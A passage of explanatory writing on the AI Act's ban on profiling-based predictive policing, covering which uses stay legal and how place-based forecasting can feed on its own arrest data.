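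The ban covers only predictions about people that are based solely on profiling. Police may still use a system to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts. Scores that draw on more than profiling are also legal, though the Act classes them as high-risk and requires developers to examine their training data for bias. Forecasts that rate places, such as PredPol's, fall outside the ban. A department may not score a resident of Northside on the address alone, but it may send a patrol to that address every night because police have recorded many arrests there. To find out whether earlier patrols led to that high number, a developer would need a measure of crime that did not come from the police, and the Act does not provide one.
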